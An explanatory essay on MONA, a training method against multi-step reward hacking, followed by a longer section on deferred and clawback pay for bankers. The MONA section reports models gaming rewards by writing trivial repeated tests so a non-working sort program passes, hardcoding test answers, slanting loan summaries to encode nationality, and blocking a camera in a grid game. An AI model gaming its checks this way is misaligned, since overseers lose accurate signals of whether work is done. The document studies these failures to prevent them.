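*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method developed at Google DeepMind and based on this position. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by behaving in a way its designers would reject if they understood it.

MONA deals only with multi-step hacks, in which no single action is enough. For example, a loan-approval system might first persuade the bank to count a loan as bad only after six missed payments instead of three, and then approve riskier borrowers.

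In state sᵢ, an ordinary RL agent learns to choose the action aᵢ with the highest expected return. A MONA agent maximises only two rewards for the current step:

Ordinary RL: r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

MONA: rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's chances in the rest of the task. Without approval, the agent would have no reason to do groundwork whose benefits come later.

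In a post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write that an ordinary RL agent gets most of its foresight from optimisation, which strengthens any early action that leads to high later rewards, even if nobody understands why it works. A MONA agent gets its foresight from the overseer instead, so training favours only plans that make sense to the overseer.

The overseer can take a long time to decide. Farquhar and colleagues allow anything from a hand-written rule to an entire research project as the basis for approval, and the agent can explain why its action is a good idea. But approval must not depend on what the action led to. When they relaxed this condition in one experiment, multi-step hacking returned.

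The agent can still do better than the person overseeing it. Suppose the approval for an action equals the return an expert would expect to earn by taking over after it. At each step, the agent then chooses the action that would be best if the expert did the rest. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that does this perfectly earns at least as much expected reward as the expert, whereas an agent that only imitated the expert could at best match the expert's reward.

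MONA differs from what many developers call process supervision. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that feedback on each step of a maths solution worked significantly better than feedback on the final answer, even when judged by whether the final answer was right. But David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told the AI safety podcast host Filan that the term now usually means step rewards that training still adds together. An agent trained on the sum can gain by using an early step to raise its reward on a later one.

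### What each agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues draw each method as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has a "control incentive" over something in the diagram if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. This requires a path of arrows from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward the agent is maximising.

According to Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper, an ordinary RL agent choosing an action has a control incentive over every state and reward from that step to the end of the task, while a MONA agent has one only over the current step's state and two rewards. The MONA agent's action still affects later states and rewards, but they do not count towards what it maximises. It therefore gains nothing by weakening a later check, although it can still gain by misleading the overseer who judges the current step.

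The theorem describes incentives and does not guarantee how a trained system will behave. A system may learn the first half of a hack because that step happens to look good, which makes the rest easier to find. It may also acquire long-term goals that the reward did not encourage.

The overseer can also misjudge the future. Filan recalled an example from the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book selling well and approves, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. Lindner accepted that such a strategy could score well under MONA, but thought training was much less likely to produce it.

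### An agent that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on programming problems with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model first wrote ten tests for a program, each stating an input and the correct output, and then wrote the program. The setup represents work that people can evaluate only with the agent's help.

A second copy of the model graded the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness. Its instructions included nothing about how much of the problem the tests covered. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The grade for the tests counted a tenth as much as the program's score.

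Both methods used exactly the same rewards. The difference was that ordinary RL also used the program's reward to train the test-writing step, while MONA did not. With some invented scores, and leaving out the length penalty and discounting, the choice of tests looks like this:

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reward for the program | 0.60 | 1.00 |
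| Total that ordinary RL uses to train test-writing | 0.69 | 1.07 |
| Total that MONA uses to train test-writing | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds. Ordinary RL earned the higher measured reward, but its programs did worse on high-quality tests not used in training.

One problem asked for a program that sorts a list of numbers. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary RL agent wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent used Python's built-in sorting function. That took eight more characters, which added 0.016 to the length penalty, so the useless program scored slightly higher on the trivial tests.

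MONA's success depended on the grader scoring thorough tests at least slightly higher than trivial ones, since nothing else in the reward would have discouraged trivial tests. Lindner told Filan that the grader probably did score thorough tests higher, despite its instructions, and that the team had not tried rewarding only correctness. He considers this bias towards thorough tests realistic, because a human reviewer would also find ten identical tests odd. The team also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it much. Lindner said he would most like to see follow-up work in more realistic settings.

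A second experiment used invented loan applications. The applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The agent first summarised the application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. With ordinary RL, it learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and so scored higher than was possible without using nationality. With MONA, it scored about as well as it could without using nationality. Changing only the nationality on an application made a large difference to the ordinary agent's results and hardly any to the MONA agent's.

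### What the method costs

MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming experiment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer. The length penalty discouraged this, but MONA did not. MONA also would not stop the shopping chatbot from exaggerating, which takes only one false answer. Liang and colleagues' hindsight training addresses that problem, but Farquhar and colleagues argue that showing overseers the consequences brings back multi-step hacks.

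They accept the trade because they expect single-step hacks to be easier to detect and less harmful. This requires short steps. Lindner suggests choosing the longest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan people could not reverse. For a research task, the developer might judge the agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day.

A second drawback is that this approach loses good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts and turned out to be excellent, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would struggle to produce it.

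Filan thinks this example overstates the loss. Commentators found the move strange but did not dismiss it, and Lee thought about it for a long time. Many other surprising moves by Go programs make sense once a player looks about ten moves ahead. Filan suggested measuring the loss by training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and seeing how far it could surpass that player.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They recommended more monitoring instead, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and do not trust the monitor to catch them all. Their advice would therefore change if models became better at hiding reward hacking.

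### Running the code instead of only reading it

Stuhlmüller and Byun say that programmers trust their code because they have reasoned about each line. But programmers also run their code, which often teaches them more. Early in the MONA experiment, the model had to write a program that returned the smaller of two numbers. It wrote one that returned x if x was greater than y, and y otherwise. A tired reviewer might miss the mistake, but running the program on 3 and 5 would reveal it, because the program would return 5.

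This is a good argument against judging work only by how it looks, which MONA does not do. In the programming experiment, the second reward came from running the program. For an agent that uses a computer, Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. He thinks this would be safe and would prevent many simple errors.

MONA does not use what people learn after a step has been judged. For example, a program may pass every test and then fail six months later because its database has grown too large. Outcome-based training could use that failure to discourage the design decision that caused it, but MONA would discourage the decision only if the overseer had foreseen the problem.

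### Byrnes's objection that the overseer knows too little

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes criticised the same idea before it was called MONA. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA* (2023), he agrees that it solves a narrow problem. Training that never rewards an action for its real-world consequences cannot reinforce an AI for gaining money or influence that happened to help it succeed. He mainly objects that an AI trained this way may not get much done.

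Byrnes compares the AI to an employee who believes the world will end whenever they press Send on an email, and that their boss will then judge the email without sending it. This employee cares only about how the next step looks, whereas even a lazy employee cares a little about what happens next week.

Suppose the AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel bolts. An overseer may be able to see that the question is reasonable. But because the AI is not trying to finish the aeroplane, the overseer also has to recognise that this question is more useful than thousands of others that look just as reasonable, which might mean repeating much of the work that led to it. Byrnes therefore expects the method to make highly capable AI much less useful, though he thought it might leave the systems of 2023 no less useful, or even make them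 more useful.

Shah expects an agent trained this way to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. If an overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, the agent can go back at the next step. The overseer can also see everything the agent has done so far. Lindner adds that judging a good research proposal is much easier than thinking of one. These replies are convincing for short tasks and self-contained proposals, but less so for the aeroplane, where the overseer could need months to read and understand the history.

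Byrnes also doubts that the method would make a very capable AI safe. To predict what an overseer will approve, the AI has to think about long-term consequences, and it may come to care about them for their own sake. Karnofsky, whose version of the idea Byrnes was discussing, replied that he hoped an AI might not develop unwanted behaviour if training did not specifically reinforce it, but that he was not claiming a guarantee.

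### Replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined what happens when approval comes from an imperfect model. Heath used one of the original MONA environments, a small grid game in which the agent can cheat by blocking a camera. In the original team's released data, the ordinary RL agent cheated 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time, but its approval came from a perfect overseer.

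Heath replaced that overseer with two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to cheating. The approval was the difference between them. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

Heath warns that the agent may have avoided cheating because it had learned to do very little. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations were run only once. Longer training might have made the agent more competent or taught it to cheat.

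## How long to wait

A principal who pays for outcomes must choose when to judge them. Waiting longer reveals more about the work, but the agent values delayed pay less, so the principal must promise more. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2019), in *Only Time Will Tell*, work out the best date for a single hidden action whose effects appear gradually. Their examples include a loan officer's decision, which a bank can judge more accurately over the life of the loan, and a bank's risk management, which is really tested only in a crisis.

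### Measuring what time reveals

The three economists measure the evidence with a likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the events so far would be if the agent had been careless with how probable they would be if the agent had been careful. In their version:

L = 1 − P(events | careless) / P(events | careful)

L is 0 when the events are equally probable whether the agent was careful or careless. It approaches 1 when a careless agent would hardly ever have produced them, and it is negative when carelessness makes them more probable.

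This measure can rank outcomes differently from a simple count of successes. In one example from the paper, a project succeeds or fails each year. A short-sighted approach succeeds half the time in every year. An approach aimed at the long run succeeds a third of the time in the first year and five ninths in the second. L is 0.325 after a failure followed by a success, and −0.35 after two successes. A principal who wants the long-run approach should therefore pay for a failure followed by a success. A bonus for a good first year would encourage the short-sighted approach.

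The maximum value of L never falls over time, because the principal keeps all earlier evidence. If both sides are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average amounts, the principal should pay only after the events that give the highest L. A dollar promised for any other event costs just as much on average but gives the agent less reason to be careful.

### The cheapest date for a loan officer's bonus

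To simplify their model, suppose careful checking costs the officer $10,000 in effort, and the bank pays a single bonus in year T if nothing has failed by then. Carelessness raises the failure rate by d a year, and the officer's annual discount rate is r higher than the bank's. A careless officer is then e^(−dT) times as likely as a careful one to reach year T without a failure, so L is 1 − e^(−dT).

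If the prospect of the bonus is worth V today to a careful officer, it is worth only V·e^(−dT) to a careless one. Checking therefore pays when V(1 − e^(−dT)) is at least $10,000. Because the bank is more patient, providing something worth V to the officer costs it V·e^(rT). The bank's expected cost is therefore

$10,000 × e^(rT) / (1 − e^(−dT))

which is lowest at

T = ln((r + d)/r) / d

With d = 0.2 and r = 0.1, the best wait is 5.5 years. If the officer is more impatient, with r = 0.2, the best wait falls to 3.5 years. The table breaks down the bank's cost in the first case. The officer's gain is the bonus's worth to the officer minus the $10,000 of effort, and the loss to impatience is money that the bank spends but the officer does not value.

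| Wait | Officer's gain | Lost to impatience | Bank's total cost | Multiple of the $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $45,200 | $5,800 | $61,000 | 6.1 |
| 4 years | $8,200 | $8,900 | $27,100 | 2.7 |
| 5.5 years | $5,000 | $11,000 | $26,000 | 2.6 |
| 8 years | $2,500 | $15,400 | $27,900 | 2.8 |

After one year a careless officer will probably still have a clean record, so the bank needs a very large bonus to make the small difference in risk matter. Waiting longer reduces the bonus needed for this, but the bank must pay the officer more to make up for the delay. These effects roughly offset each other between four and eight years, so the bank's cost stays within about 7% of the minimum. The cost is lowest at 5.5 years, and missing that by a year or so adds very little. Paying three years too soon raises the cost by 26%, compared with 10% for paying three years too late.

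The bank's cost changes little over this range, so it is a poor guide to whether waiting four years is better than waiting six. The choice can reasonably depend on other considerations, such as how easily the bank can hire people on those terms.

The best wait is longer when carelessness takes longer to show, but it never exceeds 1/r, which is 10 years here, however small d becomes. If d is 0.05 instead of 0.2, the best wait is 8.1 years and the cost is 6.75 times the cost of checking. Some carelessness therefore appears too slowly for deferred pay to deter it cheaply.

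The formula also assumes that the bank knows how impatient the officer is. Von Thadden (2019), discussing a related paper by the same three economists in *The economics of deferral and clawback requirements*, suggests that only the manager may know this. If the bank assumes r = 0.1 when it sets a bonus to be paid after 5.5 years, but the officer's r is 0.2, the bonus is worth 42% less to the officer than the bank intended, and the officer will not bother to check.

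If the agent is as patient as the principal, r is 0 and the principal should wait for all the evidence. The same holds for an AI trainer who sets the discount factor γ to 1, except that waiting slows learning.

### Better offers elsewhere, and a second payment date

The calculation so far assumes that the officer will take the job on these terms. Suppose other employers' offers force the bank to provide a package worth $20,000 to the officer, before the cost of checking. That is more than the roughly $15,000 the bank would choose at 5.5 years. With $20,000 at stake, checking is worthwhile once L reaches 0.5, which takes 3.5 years. Waiting longer would only add to the loss from impatience. If the package has to be worth $40,000, the best wait is 1.4 years. People with good offers elsewhere should therefore be paid sooner.

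In this situation, a second payment date can help if the evidence arrives in bursts. Suppose a review after one year can bring L to 0.2, and nothing more emerges until a review after five years can bring it to 0.6. If the package has to be worth $25,000, the bank needs an average L of only 0.4. It can achieve this by making half of the package's value depend on each review, which would cost $34,400. Making all of it depend on the second review would cost $41,200.

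Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp prove that two risk-neutral parties never need more than two payment dates. The bank can replace any three-date schedule with a two-date schedule that has the same average L and costs no more. If other offers do not constrain the bank, it needs only one date.

Most people are risk-averse and would rather not have all their pay depend on one day's result. The best contract for a risk-averse agent spreads pay over more dates and rewards good results as well as the very best. As time passes, the agent must also perform better to earn the same pay, which makes up for the cost of waiting. The economists compare this with private equity, where managers often have to clear a rising hurdle before they share in the profit.

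They also cite evidence that executives wait longer for their pay at companies with more growth opportunities and more research spending. This fits the theory if such companies learn little about a decision at first and much more later. The support is weak because these companies differ from others in many ways.

The model covers one action, taken at the start. But an officer who approves loans every week keeps producing new evidence, and pay still owed for old loans can also encourage care with new ones. The model also assumes that the agent cannot alter the evidence.

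### Why a longer minimum can make a bank less careful

A regulator who imposes a minimum wait has a different aim from a bank looking for the cheapest contract. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) studies a bank whose shareholders expect the government to rescue its lenders, so the bank can borrow cheaply even if it takes large risks. Shareholders keep the profits in good years and taxpayers bear part of the losses, so shareholders pay their manager to take less care than society would want.

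These shareholders want the same things under a minimum deferral period, and they can respond to it by changing the size of the bonus or paying a higher salary. This is an example of what economists call the Lucas critique, the point that a policy's effect is hard to predict from past behaviour because people adjust to the policy.

The effect would be uncertain even if the shareholders changed nothing else. The manager would have more reason to be careful, because the bank would have to survive longer before paying the bonus. But the bonus would also be worth less to the manager, who would have to wait longer and might lose it through bad luck.

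When shareholders can adjust the contract, the deferral rule works like a tax that nobody collects. It raises their cost of inducing any level of care that they would have rewarded sooner. They choose more care only if the rule reduces the cost difference between more care and less.

In an invented example that follows the model's logic, rival offers mean that the manager's package has to be worth $6 million. Evidence builds up evenly, so a bonus paid after twice as long gives the same incentive at half the size. The manager's annual discount rate is 10 percentage points higher than the bank's. Without a rule, the bank's cheapest way to get moderate care is a bonus after three years, and its cheapest way to get high care is a bonus after five. If a rule makes the bank wait longer than it wants, the bank reduces the bonus and adds salary.

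| Minimum wait | Cost of moderate care | Cost of high care | Extra cost of high care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8.1 million | $9.9 million | $1.8 million |
| 5 years | $8.3 million | $9.9 million | $1.6 million |
| 7 years | $8.6 million | $10.3 million | $1.7 million |
| 10 years | $9.1 million | $11.2 million | $2.1 million |

A five-year rule makes moderate care more expensive. It doesn't change the cost of high care, because the bank would have waited five years to pay for high care anyway. Shareholders who gain $1.65 million from high care would choose moderate care without the rule and high care with it.

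A ten-year rule makes both levels of care more expensive, but adds more to the cost of high care. Even after ten years, the manager needs a bonus they value at $3 million to take high care, compared with $1.8 million for moderate care, and delaying a larger bonus costs more. Shareholders who gain $2 million from high care would choose it without a rule but give it up under the ten-year rule.

Hoffmann and colleagues prove that, in their model, a long enough minimum wait always reduces care, and that the care shareholders are willing to pay for falls to zero as the minimum grows without limit. A minimum slightly longer than the bank would choose itself reliably increases care if the manager has good offers elsewhere. Those offers fix the value of the package, so the bank cannot get more care just by promising a larger bonus and has to wait for better evidence. The rule then makes the lower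 levels of care more expensive.

If the manager has poor offers elsewhere, the bank can also get more care by raising the bonus. A small increase in the minimum wait then helps only if evidence grows proportionally faster when the manager is more careful. If the growth rate is the same at every level of care, a small increase has no effect. If evidence grows more slowly under a careful manager, the bank would want to pay the bonus sooner when it seeks more care, so a longer minimum wait makes it less willing to pay for that care.

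Requiring malus as well changes nothing in this model, because shareholders already cancel the bonus if the bank fails. They can still move pay from bonus to salary, which the manager keeps after a failure. Extending the forfeiture to salary would prevent this. If the manager's outside offers are good enough and the waiting period is right, it could achieve the best level of care possible when nobody can observe the manager's effort. But the regulator could set that period only if it knew how quickly evidence arrives.

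In their blog post *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp recommend that regulators first make shareholders put more of their own money at risk. Shareholders with more to lose will want more care taken, and they know better than a regulator how to reward it. The economists would supplement this with moderate deferral for employees with lucrative alternatives. They doubt that one deferral period can suit executives, traders and risk managers alike.

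Von Thadden, who discussed a 2019 draft, praised the approach but noted that it needs several strong assumptions. In the model, the manager chooses only how much effort to put into keeping the bank alive, although the policy debate is mostly about deliberate risk-taking. According to the published version, which only sketches this case, the same two forces would still operate if the manager chose effort and risk separately. A rule covering every bank may also reduce what rival banks can offer, as the paper acknowledges. That matters less for traders who could join a hedge fund than for executives whose other offers come mainly from banks.

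The result depends on shareholders wanting too much risk. If the problem is instead a weak board that lets managers take risks shareholders dislike, a deferral rule could benefit shareholders too. The model still shows that regulators cannot assume a longer wait is safer, even if managers respond to deferred pay exactly as intended.

### How quickly bad decisions come to light

To set a waiting period, a regulator needs to know how long bad decisions stay hidden. The British figures mentioned earlier come from the Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP16/24* (2024), the consultation on shorter deferral, and its final policy statement. Of the risk events, 70% were discovered within four years and less than half within three, so more than a fifth surfaced in the fourth year.

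To apply the theory to these figures, suppose that only careless managers cause such events and that rival offers do not constrain the bank. L then grows in proportion to the share of events that have come to light, and waiting another year is worthwhile if that share grows by a larger percentage than the manager's impatience adds to the bank's cost. In the fourth year the share rose by at least two fifths, enough to justify waiting that year at any plausible level of impatience.

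A fifth year is harder to judge. If the manager discounts at 10% a year more than the bank, the share would have to rise from 70% to at least 77% to make the extra year worthwhile. For seven years to be better than four, it would have to reach about 94%, so most of the missing 30% would have to surface in the three extra years. The regulator's figures are a good argument against a three-year period, but without a yearly breakdown of that 30%, they cannot show whether four years is better than five or seven.

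The data have other weaknesses. They come from large firms' statements about their pay policies between 2018 and 2022, and the analysts had to make assumptions and match records from two reports. The regulator calls the findings "indicative rather than definitive". The data also exclude undiscovered misconduct, so the true share of misconduct that surfaces within four years may be lower.

The percentages are also based on the number of events, not their size, and the worst cases may take the longest to emerge. The regulator gives the example of payment protection insurance, which British banks mis-sold. Firms faced fines and compensation costs between 2011 and 2017 for activities under way at least a decade earlier. Even the former seven-year period would have been too short to cover this case.

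### The case for cutting seven years to four

British rules first set a minimum deferral period of three years. After the financial crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that regulators should be able to require banks to defer a substantial part of pay for up to ten years. In 2015 the regulator chose seven years for senior managers. It argued that five to seven years was closer to the average length of a business cycle and covered the period when the results of risky decisions were most likely to appear. Credit cycles, the longer swings in lending, can last from 8 to 30 years.

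In 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority proposed a five-year deferral period for senior managers and said that keeping a difference between them and other risk takers was "crucial" to the link between seniority and accountability. Less than a year later it set four years for both groups, arguing that other rules would continue to hold senior managers to account. One respondent had supplied data from a selected set of firms in which many problems emerged within three years, but the regulator still relied on its own 70% figure, which it had already used to support the five-year proposal.

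The regulator considers the other 30% of events within its risk tolerance, because banks can still use freezes, cuts to other awards and clawback. A freeze helps only if the investigation starts before the award vests, and cutting other awards works only if the manager still has some. If a manager leaves and the problem surfaces two years after the last award has vested, the bank can use only clawback.

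Banks also do not always use their powers to cut pay. The regulator found that in 80% of the risk events for which a bank cut somebody's unvested pay, no senior manager lost anything. It has since required banks to consider cutting the pay of people further up the management chain. If banks apply that rule seriously, it could do more for accountability than an extra year of deferral.

The faster vesting schedule may matter more than the shorter maximum wait. The loan officer's formula gives a rough comparison of the old instalments, in years three to seven, with the new ones, in years one to four. The comparison assumes that each instalment is paid only if nothing has failed by its date, and that all the instalments have the same expected cost to the bank. With d = 0.2 and r = 0.1, the old schedule costs 2.7 times the cost of diligence and the new one costs 3.5 times. A single payment after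 four years would also cost 2.7 times, so in this example the extra cost comes entirely from paying the early instalments before much is known. However, risk-averse managers prefer instalments, so a bank might have to offer more to persuade them to accept a single payment.

Competitiveness was a stated reason for the reform. Banks had told the regulator that the seven-year wait made it hard to recruit from other financial firms, from abroad and from the technology sector. Most other countries the regulator reviewed had shorter periods. The law firm Slaughter and May also links the proposed cut to the regulators' relatively new duty to support growth and competitiveness. That duty is secondary to keeping banks safe, so the regulator still had to argue that a shorter wait was safe enough.

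The theory gives the recruitment argument some support, because the best contract pays people sooner when they have good offers elsewhere. But that contract minimises the bank's costs and ignores the cost of a failure to taxpayers. Hoffmann and colleagues also find that a moderate minimum deferral period works most reliably when managers have good offers.

To support its argument about rising fixed pay, the regulator cited a 2022 Bank of England working paper, which suggested that longer deferral had led banks to raise total pay and to pay more of it as salary. In the model, a rise in salaries after a new deferral rule is a sign that the minimum deferral period is too long. The evidence here is only suggestive, because the bonus cap was also pushing salaries up.

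Four years is a minimum, and the regulator notes that a bank may keep a longer period if its risks justify one. A bank that does so alone will face the recruitment problem the Financial Stability Forum described.

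## Whether delayed or recoverable pay changes what people do

Minimum deferral periods rest on the belief that bankers take more care when their bank can still cancel their pay. In theory a longer wait could also make them less careful, because it reduces what the pay is worth to them. Researchers have looked for both effects in experiments, where they can choose who waits, and in the records of banks and listed companies.

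### A 90-day delay for Indian loan officers

Cole and colleagues recruited 206 loan officers from Indian commercial banks, who together made 14,369 lending decisions. The median officer had ten years' experience. In each session, an officer judged six real applications: four from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted, and one the lender had turned down. The researchers randomly assigned a pay scheme to each session.

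In some sessions, officers also had to pay 3 rupees to read each extra section of a file. They paid from an allowance of 108 rupees and kept whatever they didn't spend. The number of sections they bought therefore measures how much effort they put into checking.

Strong incentives rewarded officers for good loans and charged them for defaults. When officers received the money at the end of the session, they were 11 percentage points less likely to approve a bad loan than under the weaker baseline scheme, and the bank would have earned about $149 to $176 more on each loan they approved. When they had to pay for the sections they read, they bought about 1.2 more per loan, compared with an average of about four.

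The researchers then offered the same strong incentives but paid officers 90 days later. These officers bought about half a section less than officers on the weak scheme who were paid at once, so the delay reduced reading by about 1.7 sections per loan. The paper's introduction gives a smaller loss of effort, between 5% and 14%, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

Ordinary impatience can't easily explain such a large drop. Even someone who discounts future money at 50% a year values a payment due in 90 days only about 10% less than cash today. Some officers may have doubted that the researchers would pay, or thought a small sum wasn't worth coming back for. Deferring bonuses might reduce effort less at a bank with a record of paying them.

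Delay harmed other parts of the job less. Officers on strong incentives still avoided loans whose risk was hard to judge, whether they were paid immediately or later. The loans they approved under delayed pay looked somewhat less profitable, but the difference could have been due to chance. Delay also weakened the bad incentive created by paying a bonus for every approval. Under that scheme, the loans officers approved were more profitable when the bonus came 90 days later.

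The experiment measures the drawback of delaying pay but not the main benefit, which is time to find out whether borrowers repay. The researchers already knew which borrowers had repaid, so they learned nothing during the 90 days that could change an officer's pay.

Cole and colleagues also tested an imitation of a clawback, in which officers could lose 200 rupees by approving bad loans. Officers seemed to check files a little more and approve slightly fewer loans, but neither difference was statistically significant. This part of the experiment covered only 978 decisions, so it could have missed a modest effect. The experiment also left out the risk of losing a job or a promotion, which may worry a real loan officer more than losing a bonus.

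### Malus in the laboratory

*How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on malus by researchers at the Bank of England and the London School of Economics. Participants chose one of six assets with different risks and returns, first with an imaginary inheritance and then as an investment manager at an imaginary bank, a role that paid real bonuses.

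The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three bonus schemes. One group earned a bonus proportional to any positive return, and another earned the same bonus up to a cap. The third, the malus group, kept the bonus only if the asset did not lose money in the following period.

In the experiment summarised in *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (Harris and colleagues, 2019), people on a proportional bonus took more risk for the bank than they had with their own imaginary inheritance. The groups whose bonuses were capped or subject to a malus chose high-risk assets less often than the proportional group. But when the researchers paid a bonus only for returns above a high target, every group moved towards high-risk assets, and the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

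A target can undo the effect of malus. Suppose a safe asset returns 4% in every period, while a risky one returns 12% half the time and loses 8% the other half, for an average of 2%. The manager earns £1 for each percentage point of positive return.

| Bonus scheme | Average bonus, safe asset | Average bonus, risky asset |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | £4 | £6 |
| Proportional with malus | £4 | £3 |
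| Proportional, with a target of 8% | £0 | £6 |
| Malus and a target of 8% | £0 | £3 |

Malus alone makes the safe asset the better choice, because the risky asset loses money in the next period half the time. With the target, the safe asset never earns a bonus, so the manager chooses the risky asset even though malus will cancel half of its bonuses.

Paying people for beating their colleagues can have the same result. If everyone else holds the safe asset, a person can come out ahead only by holding the risky one. Harris, Tanaka and Soane tested this with 253 participants. Malus and a cap both reduced risk-taking when pay depended only on a participant's own results. When pay depended on doing better than others, participants took more risk and the two restrictions had significantly less effect. Participants took less risk when they could receive a bonus only if their team avoided a loss.

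A regulator that checks only whether a bank applies malus could therefore miss the part of the pay scheme that encourages risk. Harris and colleagues note that banks commonly use both kinds of target.

The 2018 experiment also tested effort. Participants could add up to 24 assets to their list, one for each sum of five-digit numbers they solved correctly. According to Harris and colleagues, the malus group attempted 10.3 sums on average, compared with 11.5 in the proportional group, a difference small enough to be chance. In the malus group, 7% attempted no sums, compared with 9% of the proportional group and 19% of the capped group. A cap reduces what participants can gain from finding a better asset, while malus leaves the size of the possible bonus unchanged.

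These results don't contradict the Indian ones, because the period in which malus could apply fell within the game and nobody had to wait years for the money. The sums were also small, as Harris and colleagues acknowledge, and bankers may respond differently when they could lose several hundred thousand pounds.

### People who prefer to wait

Deferred pay can also change who applies for a job. In an experiment reported in *Deferred pay* (Sheedy, Zhang and Liao, 2023), students and financial professionals worked for an imaginary financial firm and competed with one another for pay. They had to complete as many transactions as possible without breaking the firm's rules on risk. They could choose performance pay straight away or a larger amount later, which they would lose if the firm discovered misconduct.

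Radical Compliance's *Study* (2022) reports that deferral significantly reduced misconduct and that more productive participants tended to choose it. Participants who chose immediate pay were more likely to break the rules. Sheedy and colleagues argue that a skilled person who follows the rules has little to fear from a longer check, and benefits if rivals can no longer win by cheating.

This is a reply to the Financial Stability Forum's concern that if only one bank deferred bonuses, it would lose its best people. The reply depends on the bank paying extra for the wait, as in the experiment. Some of the benefit would disappear if every bank deferred bonuses, because careless applicants could no longer avoid deferral by choosing another bank.

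Misconduct fell partly because a longer wait for pay gave the firm more time to find it. This is an advantage of deferral for employers, but only if someone uses the time to look.

### UK banks after the pay rules

Evidence from real banks is harder to interpret because nobody assigned the rules at random. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) summarises a study by Kleymenova and Tuna that compared UK banks with non-financial firms and with banks in other countries. After the UK introduced its pay code, its banks contributed less to systemic risk and became less exposed to it. Systemic risk is the danger that trouble at one institution will spread through the financial system.

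Deferral may have contributed, but the code also contained other requirements. British banks were also recovering from a crisis and adapting to other new regulation. Comparing them with foreign banks accounts for changes that affected banks everywhere, but not for changes specific to Britain.

Sakalauskaite and Harris studied a narrower change, using confidential data from six large UK banks between 2014 and 2019. In 2016 the regulator raised the minimum deferral period for some senior risk takers to five or seven years, when most banks had been using three. The minimum stayed the same for other risk takers at the same banks. The researchers compared how the two groups' pay changed, a method called difference-in-differences, which cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a bad year for the bank.

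Total pay rose more for people who now had to wait longer for their bonuses, as it would have to for a bank's offer to stay equally attractive. For someone who discounts money at 10% a year, a bonus that moves from year three to year five has to be 21% larger to be worth the same.

The people affected were more senior, though, and some may have been promoted in 2016. New rules making senior managers personally accountable also took effect that year, and banks may have paid them more for that. Sakalauskaite and Harris found that pay also rose for risk takers who faced longer deferral but not the accountability rules. They could not observe promotions directly, so they describe the link between deferral and higher pay as suggestive.

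Banks also reduced the part of bonuses that they deferred voluntarily. In 2015 they deferred, on average, about 5% of bonuses beyond what the rules required. For the affected staff, this extra deferral nearly halved in 2016. On a £1 million bonus, the extra amount at risk would have fallen from £50,000 to a little over £25,000. The change is small, but it is the opposite of what the regulator wanted.

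Fixed pay also grew faster for the affected group, but Sakalauskaite and Harris found no evidence that bonuses had become a smaller share of its pay. This weakens the regulator's argument that longer deferral pushed pay into salaries. The paper has clearer evidence of such a shift near the bonus cap, which was twice fixed pay. When a banker's bonus came close to the cap, that banker's fixed pay grew about 5% more the next year than that of similar colleagues. Only about 4% of the bankers in the data were that close.

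The data show what banks may have paid for longer deferral, but not whether the bankers became more careful.

### Why companies that choose clawbacks are different

Most research on clawbacks comes from the United States, where many companies adopted them before the law required it. About 39% of the companies in the S&P 500 had one by early 2010. Chan and colleagues (2012), in *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior*, compared adopters with companies that had no clawback, before and after adoption. They left out financial firms, so their results provide little direct evidence about banks.

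The likelihood of misstated accounts fell significantly more among the adopters. Share prices also responded more strongly to their earnings announcements, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Auditors charged lower fees, finished sooner and reported fewer serious weaknesses in the companies' financial controls.

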